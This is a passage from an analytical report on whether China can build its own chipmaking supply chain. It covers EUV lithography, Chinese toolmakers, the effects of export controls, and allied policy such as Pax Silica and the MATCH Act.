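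The Chinese company Huawei has recruited people from ASML and TSMC, but each of them knows only part of an EUV machine. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, told Nikkei Asia that people who worked on the light source usually don't know how the optics work. The German optics firm Zeiss said that the optical system for ASML's newest EUV machine took more than 10 million working hours, and that one system takes a year to produce. Fouquet has an interest in making his product sound impossible to copy. Lin Burn-Jeng, a lithography expert who used to work at TSMC, doesn't have that particular interest, but he similarly says that money isn't enough without support from chipmakers and accumulated experience.

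Chipmakers gain that experience by running wafers. They change a setting, wait for the wafers to finish, measure what went wrong and try again, often with the toolmaker's engineers in the fab. Using industry data for 2004 to 2019, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) estimate a learning rate of around 22% in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, which usually means that unit costs fall by 22% each time cumulative output doubles. If neither learned from anyone else, a producer with ten times a newcomer's cumulative output would then have unit costs about 44% of the newcomer's (0.78 raised to the power log₂10).

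Goldberg and colleagues find substantial learning across borders, probably through shared customers, suppliers and technology transfers. They also find that no country outside the United States has developed a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. This is the best historical evidence for the sceptics, because export controls are designed to stop such transfers. But China's fabs have run Dutch, American and Japanese machines for years, and its engineers keep what they learned from them.

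### How Nikon and Canon lost the race for EUV

Japan's Nikon and Canon led the world in lithography sales in the mid-1990s. Both spent years working on a successor to DUV, but neither brought an EUV machine to volume production.

Canon at first invested heavily in printing with X-rays and Nikon in printing with electron beams, both rivals to EUV. These choices were reasonable at the time, since an American industry task force ranked EUV only fourth among the candidates in 1997. Canon announced in 2000 that it would stop its X-ray work, and Nikon gave up on selling electron-beam machines in 2005 because the machines could not print wafers fast enough. Both companies also worked on EUV, but by 2003 observers were already describing Japan as trying to catch up.

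US policy had put the Japanese lithography companies further behind. From 1997, EUV LLC, a consortium led by Intel, paid for EUV research at American national laboratories. The US government would not let the consortium license the results to the Japanese companies, which Washington then saw as the main threat to American industry. ASML joined in 1999, after promising to build an American factory and buy 55% of the components for its EUV machines from American suppliers. The consortium's former head later wrote that excluding the Japanese companies had prevented robust competition in EUV.

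In 2001 the companies were quoting $15 million to $20 million for a future EUV machine, but ASML's first pre-production system, shipped in 2010, cost $120 million. Canon had decided to abandon EUV by 2009, and Nikon followed in 2011. ASML was short of cash, and Intel, Samsung and TSMC rescued the project in 2012 by committing a total of $6 billion, partly in return for ASML shares. Products made with EUV didn't go on sale for another seven years.

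VerWey's account shows that mastering one generation of lithography does not guarantee a company success in the next. Nikon and Canon had decades of experience, loyal customers and access to most of the world's suppliers. China's lithography companies have much less of all three, and they face stricter controls than the Japanese companies ever did.

Still, Nikon stopped because the cost had outgrown the likely return, as a rival was ahead and customers could buy from it instead. Chinese customers can't buy EUV machines from ASML, and Beijing may pay for a machine that would never make a profit. Nikon and Canon were also developing a technology that might not have worked at all. In 2005 a keynote speaker at an industry event predicted that nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV. Chinese engineers know that EUV works and which approach succeeded, so copying it may take less time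 than the twenty-odd years ASML needed.

The case applies even less to older machines. Nikon can build immersion DUV tools but has trouble selling them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nikon plans to undercut ASML on price*, Nikon shipped 11 machines of the class that includes immersion DUV in the year to March 2024, and none in the first three quarters of its 2025 fiscal year. Nikon's machines lose to ASML's in an open market, but they would be very valuable to a country that ASML couldn't supply.

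### The leaders keep improving

By the time anyone copies today's best chipmaking machine, there will be a better one. Ye and colleagues estimate that each new generation of chips requires upgrades to existing tools and 10 to 20% more types of tools. DW compares China's advanced chips with those TSMC released in 2018, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel have since reached the 2 nm process.

Canon has this problem with its nanoimprint machine, an alternative to EUV that stamps the pattern onto the wafer. Bits&Chips' *Nanoimprint lithography won't compete with EUV anytime soon* puts its speed at about 25 wafers an hour, or about 100 for a cluster of machines. Current EUV machines are at least twice as fast as the cluster, and ASML is aiming for 400 to 500 wafers an hour within a few years.

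A Chinese company that wants to sell chips abroad has to keep up with the frontier, but a government that wants a secure supply of chips at a fixed node does not. The frontier is also getting harder to advance as transistors approach physical limits.

### What a captive market costs

Chinese toolmakers have customers who would otherwise buy foreign equipment. Van Gerven reports that Beijing now requires chipmakers to buy at least half of their new production equipment from domestic suppliers before it approves an expansion. Nikkei Asia reported that domestic equipment caused significant yield losses at both SMIC and the memory maker CXMT, and one Chinese equipment executive said that fabs kept using the tools because they had "no choice".

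All the major Chinese vendors of wafer-fab equipment had record revenue in 2025, but their gross margins fell as they cut prices to win orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. Ye and colleagues complain that almost every kind of tool China has learned to make now has more than five domestic suppliers, many of which duplicate one another's products. They blame easy money from stock listings and local governments, as well as American controls, which pushed companies to broaden their product ranges instead of developing tools for processes below 14 nm. CSET thought subsidies probably exceeded what the young industry could use efficiently.

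These costs slow China down, but SMIC's losses also partly pay for learning, since every bad wafer gives a toolmaker information that it could not get from a laboratory. Protection is expensive, as the sceptics say, but whether it is too expensive depends on how much Beijing will pay, and so far it has been willing to pay a lot.

### The gaps outside lithography

China has made rapid gains in etching and in most kinds of deposition. Elsewhere its position is mixed.

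- **Design software.** China has more than 100 developers in a market that American firms dominate, by the count of TrendForce's *“China's ASML” by 2030?* (2026), but the number is a sign of dispersion more than strength. Advanced design software has to model what a particular factory can print, so its makers improve it together with the leading foundries, and China's developers have few such partners.
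- **Silicon wafers.** China's sizeable share of the market for chip materials as a whole conceals a weakness here. Oxford Economics expects the purity and quality needed for advanced chips to make wafers a bottleneck, and Chinese executives agree.
- **Photoresist.** Jiangsu Nata, one of the first Chinese companies to develop a resist for advanced DUV machines, earned just over 10 million yuan ($1.44 million) from it in 2024, according to China Daily's *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency*. This gap may be closing. In March 2026 DIGITIMES Asia's *China's photoresist push moves from lab wins to mass supply* described suppliers moving beyond pilot tests. EUV resist is a separate product, and still almost entirely Japanese.
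- **Inspection and measurement.** The American specialist KLA alone has 6.8% of China's whole equipment market. High-end inspection tools still come from foreign vendors, as Yole Group notes, and in September 2026 the South Korean newspaper Financial News still saw a large technological gap. Poor inspection also holds back other steps, because a fab can't fix defects that it can't find.

Progress can be just as uneven within a single category of tools. CSET found that Chinese firms had 7% of the world market for deposition tools in 2024 but less than 1% for atomic layer deposition, which builds films one layer of atoms at a time and is critical for the most advanced chips. These market shares trail current developments and exclude tools that a conglomerate makes for its own use, so Huawei's efforts could be further along than these figures reflect.

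### What China's chip executives admit

In March 2026 the press reported on an unusually frank article by thirteen leading figures in Chinese chipmaking, including Wang Yangyuan, a co-founder of SMIC, and the chairmen of the toolmaker Naura, the memory maker YMTC and the design-software company Empyrean. In *Building an independent and controllable integrated circuit industry system*, Wang, Bu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the industry's real achievements but call it small, dispersed and weak. They write that suppliers and their customers have no good way to share the risk of new products failing in trials, and that China has done too little to turn its talk of a "national effort" into practical action.

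*Leading executives call for Chinese tech self-sufficiency plan* (Ma, 2026) names design software, EUV lithography and advanced silicon wafers as the areas where China most needs a breakthrough between 2026 and 2030. On EUV, it reports "breakthrough progress" with light sources, wafer stages and optics, but says that combining them into a stable machine remains very difficult. The executives describe ASML as an "integrator" and ask how China can create an integrator of its own, with the power to direct money and people across institutions. This is close to the sceptics' argument, but the executives' companies would benefit from a national programme, so they have reason both to stress the problem and to present it as solvable.

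Their targets for 2030 are to meet 80% of China's chip demand from domestic suppliers, to reach stable production at 14 nm, and to build and test a 7 nm line that uses only Chinese equipment. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026), citing Nikkei, puts the self-sufficiency rate at 33% in 2024. The 7 nm target is a much better measure of independence than the 80% target, which China could meet with foreign machines, but a tested line would need more work before volume production. If China met the 7 nm target on time, it would have an all-domestic trial line for a node that TSMC was selling in 2018.

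Earlier plans give some reason to doubt these dates. The 2015 roadmap for Made in China 2025 called for Chinese companies to supply half of the country's 90 nm lithography machines before 2020, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. By 2024 Chinese companies still had almost none of the world lithography market, and only 4% even for one of the older types of machine. But for most of that period Chinese fabs could freely buy foreign DUV machines, so they had little reason to accept worse domestic ones, and they have a far stronger incentive to do so now.

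### Matching the frontier or making older chips

Most of the sceptics' evidence concerns the most advanced technology. It supports the claim that China will struggle to match ASML, TSMC and their suppliers, but not the stronger claim that China can't build a usable supply chain for older chips. Didier Scemama, an analyst at BofA Global Research, thought Chinese lithography was highly unlikely to compete with ASML's, but he expected it to progress eventually and to be "good enough for China".

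Several steps of the argument are weaker at 7 nm. The target is fixed, and SMIC already knows how to run the process, so Chinese toolmakers have an experienced customer and can compare their machines with foreign ones in the same fab. They can also avoid EUV by using DUV, though ASML estimates that a 7 nm chip then needs 34 lithography steps instead of nine. But China would still need every tool, component and material at the same time. Ye and colleagues, who do not dismiss Chinese progress, claim only preliminary independence at mature nodes and still see weaknesses in advanced tools and their components.

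An older-generation supply chain might also be able to make phone chips but not AI chips. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) examined a Huawei phone processor that SMIC had made with DUV on its newer N+3 process. The chip was good enough for a commercial phone, but TechInsights expected low yields on the much larger chips that data centres use. Yields on a new process usually improve with practice, but a working 7 nm or even 5 nm phone chip is weak evidence that the same supply chain can supply AI chips.

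The sceptics and the optimists also sometimes disagree less than they seem to. Rühlig thinks China may need "a decade or so" to catch up. Li reports in *China's chip architect says country is entering 'uncharted territory'* that Wei Shaojun, who co-wrote the executives' article, has said China could stop relying on foreign technology within a decade. Rühlig means catching up with the leaders, whereas Wei means self-sufficiency, which China could achieve while remaining several generations behind.

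## The case that China will build its own complete supply chain

People who agree with Wei that China could become self-sufficient within a decade think it doesn't face the commercial pressures that stopped Nikon. Beijing treats chips as a matter of national security, so it can keep paying for tools that lose money and press Chinese fabs to buy them.

China's market is big enough to support its toolmakers for a long time. Chinese fabs spent $49.3 billion on equipment in 2025, more than fabs in any other country, according to the Chinese business newspaper Yicai (2026). Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, had revenue of 31.5 billion yuan (about $4.7 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, so it could grow to several times its size without exporting anything.

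### Where the money comes from

The best-known source of public funding is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund". The House Select Committee on the CCP puts the fund's first two rounds, in 2014 and 2019, at a combined $52 billion. The third, from 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or roughly $48 billion. The committee cites an estimate of $73 billion in direct state funding between 2014 and 2021. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* gives $150 billion for all public funding since 2014 or 2015. These estimates overlap, so they can't be added together.

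*Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an American Affairs essay by the China technology analyst Paul Triolo, reports that the fund's third round has paid out slowly because officials became cautious after earlier corruption scandals. One investment that Triolo could identify, 450 million yuan for the toolmaker Piotech, is about 0.1% of the fund. A newer state fund, the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund, aims to raise up to 1 trillion yuan ($144 billion) for chips, AI and other technologies, and plans to wait 15 to 20 years for its returns. The House committee doubts that Chinese toolmakers could put much more money to use.

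Sales to Chinese chipmakers may now matter more to China's equipment makers than subsidies do. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the memory maker CXMT had revenue of 118.7 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026. That is seven times as much as a year earlier, and more than a third of the Big Fund's third round. Not all of this revenue is profit, and much of the increase came from a worldwide memory shortage that will end at some point. But while the shortage lasts, CXMT can pay for many Chinese machines, and American companies can't sell it their own machines.

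### What the toolmakers sell

Among the Chinese toolmakers, Naura has the broadest range, AMEC is strongest in etching, Piotech in deposition, and ACM Research's Shanghai company in cleaning. The table gives the research firm MIR's estimates of the share of China's spending that went to domestic tools, as reproduced by the Chinese trade site Xinzhixun (2026).

| Kind of tool | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
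| All wafer-processing tools | 10% | 21% |
| Etching | 10% | 37% |
| Cleaning | 23% | 30% |
| Packaging and testing | 19% | 36% |

Chinese firms' shares of the world market are smaller. CSET's *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026) puts their share of world sales in 2025 at 12.6% for polishing tools, 10.2% for etching and cleaning, 9.8% for deposition and 0.2% for lithography. Their largest gain in a year was 2.8 percentage points, in ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. They had been losing ground there for five years. They lost world share in every major category of assembly, testing and packaging tools.

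The two localization rates for 2025 that the sceptics' evidence left unexplained, about 23% and 35%, are compatible. The lower figure is a share of spending on new equipment and the higher one a share of the tools installed, according to the South Korean newspaper ETNews (2026). If both cover the same machines, the average Chinese tool cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one. Some of that gap is discounting, and some must come from the very expensive lithography machines on the foreign side. China therefore looks closer to independence when measured by machines installed than by money spent. The installed share is still rising quickly, from about 25% in 2024, according to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026).

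Sales growth among Chinese toolmakers has become less even. Nine of the ten listed companies raised revenue by 13.9% to 49.1% in the first half of 2026, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*. In the third quarter, Naura's growth fell to 1.3%, while world billings for chipmaking equipment rose 45%, according to SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association. Naura's gross margin for the first nine months of the year slipped from 41.4% to 39.4%. The company blamed new products still on trial with customers, more expensive components and discounts for large buyers.

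One bad quarter is weak evidence of a plateau. Naura's was measured against an exceptionally strong quarter in 2025, and a toolmaker can book a sale only after the customer has installed and approved the machine, which typically takes 3 to 24 months. Orders are a better guide to future sales. ACM's Shanghai company had 17.1 billion yuan of orders in late September, up 88% from a year earlier, and AMEC had more than 18 billion yuan, with deliveries of its established products booked into the first half of 2027. Profits are a worse guide, since AMEC's more than tripled in nine months largely because of gains on shares it held in other companies.

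Chinese toolmakers are also taking on harder work. By the end of 2024 AMEC had more than 5,000 etching chambers in customers' plants, and Naura has announced an installed base of 3,000. Reuters' *China Imposes 50% Local Sourcing Rule for Chipmakers* reports that Naura has deployed etching tools at 14 nm and was testing them on SMIC's 7 nm line in late 2025. AMEC's chairman told China Daily (2026) that the company would soon finish developing more than 20 kinds of deposition tool that foreign governments restrict, and nearly 40 by 2029. This is a company's promise in a state newspaper, and a finished design may still need years of trials in a fab.

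### Targets and the rule for new fabs

Official targets have a poor record. The roadmap that accompanied Made in China 2025 called for domestic immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The House committee found that China had no commercially viable machine of either kind by 2025. A newer goal, 70% self-sufficiency by 2028, comes from an unofficial summary of a meeting with Xi Jinping. It is widely repeated as a promise by Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, but Triolo traces it to reports that a Chinese trade outlet called unconfirmed.

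The requirement that new fabs buy half their equipment from domestic suppliers has more effect in practice, although Beijing has never published it. Triolo describes it as aimed mainly at memory and at logic chips above 28 nm, with considerable leeway for advanced production, where there may not be enough good domestic tools. A fab could therefore satisfy Beijing while still using mostly foreign equipment on its AI chip lines.

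Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) is the most interesting test so far. It makes NAND flash, the memory that stores data when the power is off. Its designs stack cells in many layers, so they depend more on etching and deposition than on the finest lithography. YMTC has had no American tools or servicing since 2022. In February 2026 Triolo wrote that the company had a fully domestic line for advanced NAND and that its third fab would reportedly be all-domestic too. Nine months later Wang (2026) reported in *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* that the company planned to use as much as 70% domestic equipment in its fourth fab, which Wang called a substantial increase over its existing operations. The earlier claim was probably too optimistic, or it covered one small line, but even 70% would have been hard to imagine in 2021.

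### Solar panels, batteries and cars

Optimists often point out that people have underestimated Chinese industry before. China now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels and more than 70% of its lithium-ion batteries and electric cars. Its early products were often worse than foreign ones. The state tolerated years of waste while dozens of firms competed for the home market, and the survivors became very good at making things cheaply.

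Batteries are the closest parallel. From 2015 to 2019 the government tied subsidies for electric cars to a list of approved battery makers that excluded the leading South Korean companies. Carmakers turned to Chinese suppliers such as CATL, which learned by producing at scale. The rule for new fabs gives Naura and AMEC similarly captive customers. Both are growing fast, but with overlapping products and thinning margins, a pattern already seen in solar panels.

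Chinese solar companies could buy their first production lines from European and American equipment makers, then switch to Chinese machines once they knew the trade. But China lacks the machines it needs for advanced chips, and nobody will legally sell it the best ones. Electric cars also helped newcomers compete, because decades of experience with petrol engines suddenly mattered much less. Nothing comparable has happened in chipmaking, although Chinese researchers hope an alternative EUV light source will bring a similar shift.

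Small shortfalls in quality also matter more in chipmaking. A customer may accept a less efficient solar panel if it is cheap, but small faults in chipmaking compound from step to step. If a chip goes through 500 steps and each step ruins one chip in a thousand, about 61% of the chips survive. If each step ruins two in a thousand, only about 37% survive.

China has done less well where a product depends on long experience and a few specialised suppliers. Its C919 airliner has carried passengers since 2023 but uses engines from a French-American joint venture. Triolo, who is far more optimistic than most Western analysts, also calls semiconductors "very different from other sectors" because of their global supply chains and complicated tools. The solar comparison is a fairly good guide to cleaning and much of etching but a poor one to lithography, so it is also a poor guide to when China will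 have a complete supply chain.

### Do export controls speed China up?

Before the export controls, Chinese fabs had little reason to try Chinese tools. American and Japanese machines already worked, and a bad domestic one could spoil wafers worth far more than the fab saved by buying it. Chinese toolmakers therefore had no production line where they could find their mistakes, so their next machines were not much better. The controls took away the foreign option, so a fab now has to help its domestic supplier fix the tool. The supplier gains experience and revenue, and the next fab to buy from it takes less of a risk.

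Triolo makes the fullest version of this argument and calls the October 2022 controls "rocket fuel" for Chinese toolmakers. Triolo writes that before the controls, engineers in the Chinese industry would have thought the current pace of replacing foreign tools both undesirable and impractical. YMTC once played American and Japanese suppliers off against each other, but it now manages with AMEC and Naura, which have gone from copying foreign designs to improving their own. Triolo forecasts that by 2028 every new Chinese fab could run with half its tools made in China, even without state support. Most of Triolo's sources are anonymous people in or close to the industry, so outsiders can't check much of this.

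Some of the loudest support for this view comes from companies that lose sales because of the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the chip controls a "failure" in May 2025. Huang may be right, but Nvidia would gain billions of dollars from looser rules. Controls on finished chips also work differently from controls on tools. A ban on Nvidia chips sends customers to Huawei, but it doesn't help SMIC get better etching machines. ASML has a similar interest in selling to China, but Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, said that if China could not grow, "the fabs would be built somewhere else" and ASML's outlook for 2030 would change little.

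If export controls help Chinese toolmakers by giving them customers, domestic tools should gain most where the controls restrict imports most, and they should gain more than they would have without the controls. The evidence for the first prediction is mixed. Etching fits well, since American firms had been strong suppliers and the domestic share almost quadrupled in four years. Lithography doesn't, because China has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019 and still has no commercial one of its own for chipmakers to buy instead.

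Foreign toolmakers' sales also suggest that American controls may not be the main force behind Chinese purchases. If they were, American companies would probably have suffered most. Five large Japanese toolmakers' combined sales to China fell 12% in the year to March 2026, the first such fall on record, and sales by the three that make wafer-processing tools fell 20%. Yet American toolmakers, which face the tightest rules, still earned between 24% and 34% of their revenue in China in early 2026, and Lam Research's share had risen by eight points in a year. Beijing's own purchasing rule may explain part of the pattern. One person told Reuters that this rule had accelerated Naura's results in etching, and did not credit the controls.

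China was already trying to replace foreign tools before the controls, and nobody can observe what would have happened without them. CSIS points out that the 2015 roadmap, issued well before Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE in April 2018, set a goal of largely replacing imports in key industries with Chinese products by 2025. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, a period that began almost three years before the broad controls.

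This reply shows that Beijing didn't need American pressure to want independence. It is less convincing about the fabs, which for years bought the best machines available despite Beijing's wishes. The controls gave the fabs their own reason to want independence too. It therefore seems plausible that the controls sped up the replacement of ordinary tools, though nobody has measured by how much.

Even if the controls bring forward the date of a complete Chinese supply chain, they could still succeed in leaving China with fewer advanced chips every year until then. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* notes that the American rules of December 2024 openly aimed to "impair" Chinese production. A government that cares most about the next five years of AI could reasonably accept that trade-off, while one that cares about its leverage in 2040 might not.

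Triolo goes further and argues that relaxing the tool controls is now the only way Washington could slow China's toolmakers. That might have worked in 2022, but now probably too few fabs would return to American suppliers to reverse the shift to domestic tools. By late 2026 fabs have learned to use those tools, Beijing polices how many they buy, and Chinese managers know that Washington can revoke a licence without warning.

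### What the loopholes supplied

The controls have never properly tested either theory, because China kept buying foreign tools on a huge scale. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that the five leading foreign toolmakers sold China $38 billion of equipment and services in 2024, which was 39% of their worldwide revenue and 66% more than in 2022. The committee wants much tighter controls, but its sales figures come from the companies themselves.

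Three features of the rules made this possible:

- **Tools with more than one use.** Many etching, deposition and inspection machines work at both old and advanced nodes. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, accused SMIC of buying tools for "28 nm" production and using them at 7 nm.
- **Bans on named companies.** A supplier that could no longer sell to one Chinese fab could often sell to a newer one. The committee thinks Lam may have moved some sales in this way to substitute companies, which Washington did not restrict until about December 2024. Even the named companies could get machines, since the Commerce Department went on granting licences for SMIC after listing it in 2020.
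- **Different rules among allies.** Japan and the Netherlands controlled fewer tools and customers, so their companies could make sales that American ones couldn't. In 2024 more than half of the immersion DUV machines that ASML sold went to China.

Imports have held up since then. China bought a record amount of foreign chipmaking equipment in 2025, according to Silverado (2026), an American policy group. This may have been the worst combination for Washington, because the threat of a cut-off frightened Chinese fabs into helping domestic suppliers, while the actual restrictions left them with plenty of foreign machines to keep producing and to learn from. A full ban would have hurt China more in the short run, but nobody knows whether Chinese toolmakers could have learned without foreign equipment running beside their own.

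### What the optimists need to be right about

To complete a supply chain even at an older node, China would have to extend its gains in etching to the tools where it remains weak. At the start of 2026, the domestic share was still below 25% in inspection and ion implantation. Chinese makers produce about five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, according to James (2026), *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

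A complete Chinese supply chain would also need chipmaking machines built from Chinese parts. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment claims that domestic suppliers provide more than 90% of the key components in its wafer-printing systems, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Even if that is true, a shortage of the remaining components could still prevent a machine from being finished. Naura has warned that shortages of some materials may delay deliveries, and Li (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*, describes component supply as a constraint across the industry. Neither the warning nor the article shows that the scarce items are foreign, and some shortages would be normal with world demand so high. Still, if Chinese toolmakers depend on imported parts, the chokepoint has only moved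 from the machines to their components.

Experience in memory then has to carry over to processors. Triolo expects it to, but concedes that memory is somewhat easier. Naura's trials at SMIC are an early sign that it may, though equipping a production line takes much more than passing a trial in one etching step. China will also have to keep its imported machines running until domestic ones can replace them, and keep funding the effort after the memory boom ends.

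YMTC's fourth fab should show roughly how soon China could have a complete supply chain. YMTC has had four years of practice at doing without American tools, and it makes a type of chip that suits Chinese equipment unusually well. If its new fab opens with 30% foreign machines, an all-Chinese line for AI processors will probably come years later.

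## Whether the United States, Europe and their Asian partners form one bloc

As long as China lacks a complete chip supply chain, what its chipmakers can buy depends on whether the other allies also refuse to sell what one ally has blocked. One view is that the allies already act as a bloc led by Washington, since American rules apply to almost every important company and no ally has openly defied them. The other is that they are separate powers that happened to agree on restricting EUV machines and will stop cooperating once it becomes expensive. A bill now before the US Congress could test both views in 2027.

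### How American rules reach foreign companies

American export controls can apply to goods that never pass through the United States. A machine built abroad is covered if controlled American parts and software make up more than a set share of its value, normally 25% for a sale to China and zero for some sensitive goods. The foreign direct product rule can cover even goods that contain nothing American, if they were made with certain American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced fab has American etching and inspection machines, so this rule can in principle apply to almost any advanced chip.

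The US foreign direct product rule proved effective in 2020, when Washington applied it to chips made for Huawei. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September, even though Huawei was its second-largest customer and Taiwan's government had not banned the sales.

Washington has been more careful with governments that have their own export controls on the same goods. When it extended the direct product rule to more chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries, but not those from South Korea or Taiwan. TrendForce describes the result as separate national systems, with Japan's covering 23 categories of equipment.

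If Washington withdrew the exemption, the Dutch government could object, but ASML would probably obey. The company makes light sources in San Diego and sells to Intel and Micron, so it has too much to lose in the United States. European companies faced a similar choice in 2018, when Washington restored its sanctions on Iran. The EU forbade them to comply, but most of the large ones left Iran anyway.

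Over time, companies can respond by removing American parts. After Washington tightened its satellite rules in 1999, the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space sold satellites advertised as free of controlled American components, and China launched several of them. Thales dropped the product line in 2013, after an American supplier was found to have sold it controlled parts. ASML would find it harder to remove American parts from its EUV machines, because their light source is American. It would have more options for its DUV machines, since the Japanese company Gigaphoton also makes DUV light sources.

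### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, is the closest the allies have to a shared organisation for AI supply chains. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reported that Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD attended the launch as guests. The Netherlands did not sign at that stage.

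Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that nine new parties, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined the group at a summit in Washington in June 2026. By August the declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on spreading access to AI.

This is strong evidence for people who see a bloc, because governments that had only attended as guests chose to join while the Dutch were already fighting Washington over ASML. But the declaration covers investment, minerals, energy and supply chain cooperation, and does not oblige members to turn away Chinese buyers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some Indian commentators called Pax Silica a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints, whereas the State Department always presented it as more about AI than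 semiconductors.

The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 is closer to export control, because it aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026).

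The Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan are not on that list, so the signatories could not decide among themselves who gets EUV machines or most of the world's advanced chips. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates buy AI chips but make none, so their signatures may help curb smuggling but add no control over production.

### The MATCH Act

The Dutch government publicly rejected the U.S. *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) two days after the San Francisco Declaration made the news. The bill would require the United States to extend its own rules to allied toolmakers if their governments did not adopt equivalent ones.

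Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026. Their complaint is what the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) calls "allied asymmetry": allied companies can sell and service tools in China that American companies cannot. As introduced, the bill would work in stages:

1. Within 60 days of enactment, the Commerce and State Departments list the tools and Chinese plants to be covered. They start negotiating with the allies at once.
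2. By day 150, they either certify that every allied supplier country has adopted matching controls or name the countries that have not. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps.
3. For the countries they have named, they bring the tools under American control, either directly or by restricting the American components inside.
4. If an ally later adopts matching controls, they may lift the American ones. They must restore them if the ally weakens its rules. The whole act expires after five years.

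The list of tools would have to include every immersion DUV machine, whatever its performance, and the etching and deposition tools used to make the vertical connections in HBM. Foreign companies' existing plants in China would be exempt, which would protect Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC.

The bill reaches so far because it would cover foreign tools with any controlled American content, and even those containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Nearly every modern machine contains such a chip, so toolmakers could not escape the bill simply by replacing their American parts.

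Limits on servicing chipmaking machines may matter as much as limits on selling them. China has imported hundreds of Dutch immersion machines, and the Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) says they need constant servicing from ASML. The bill would require a licence for any servicing at a covered plant, and the policy would be to refuse it. It defines servicing to include repairs, software updates, remote diagnosis, training and advice on adjusting a process. FDD Action (2026) argues that this could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. Both groups are campaigning for the bill. The effect would depend on how well Chinese engineers could maintain the machines and find spare parts.

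Congress has softened the bill since April. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an early change dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut very deep holes for memory chips. In June the bill's House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered a milder version as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would give allies 240 days, with a possible 60 more, and replace the policy of denial with a "presumption of denial", leaving officials room to approve some sales. It also calls for officials to consider controls on particular components, including DUV light sources, optics and lasers.

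By July lawmakers had moved to attach the MATCH Act and two other chip measures to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On the morning of 8 December the MATCH Act still looked as though it might slip to 2027, because Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought it too broad. Later that day a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill with the act included.

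In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), former White House official Chris McGuire said this version of the bill was softer than the original but would still ban exports to China of several critical tools that use American technology and are currently allowed. The House could vote within days, but the Senate and President Trump also have to approve the bill. If it became law on 31 December 2026, a 150-day deadline would fall at the end of May 2027 and a 240-day deadline in late August.

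### The Dutch and European objections

*Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 18 November that the Dutch government had called the reach of the US MATCH Act over ASML's sales "unacceptable between partners". By 26 November the Dutch parliament had backed ASML, according to *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, promised to do "everything in their power" to stop the bill, and Sjoerdsma arranged talks in Washington for 9 and 10 December. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

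Chinese customers account for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). An earlier IO+ article, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. China's share was much larger in 2024, so ASML could withstand the loss more easily now, particularly while chipmakers elsewhere are short of capacity.

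The Dutch objection is only partly about money. They accept that some sales are dangerous, but they object to the United States making the decision. In 2024 the Dutch government extended its licensing to two older immersion models, which meant ASML would apply to it for permission instead of to the American government. The MATCH Act would reverse that.

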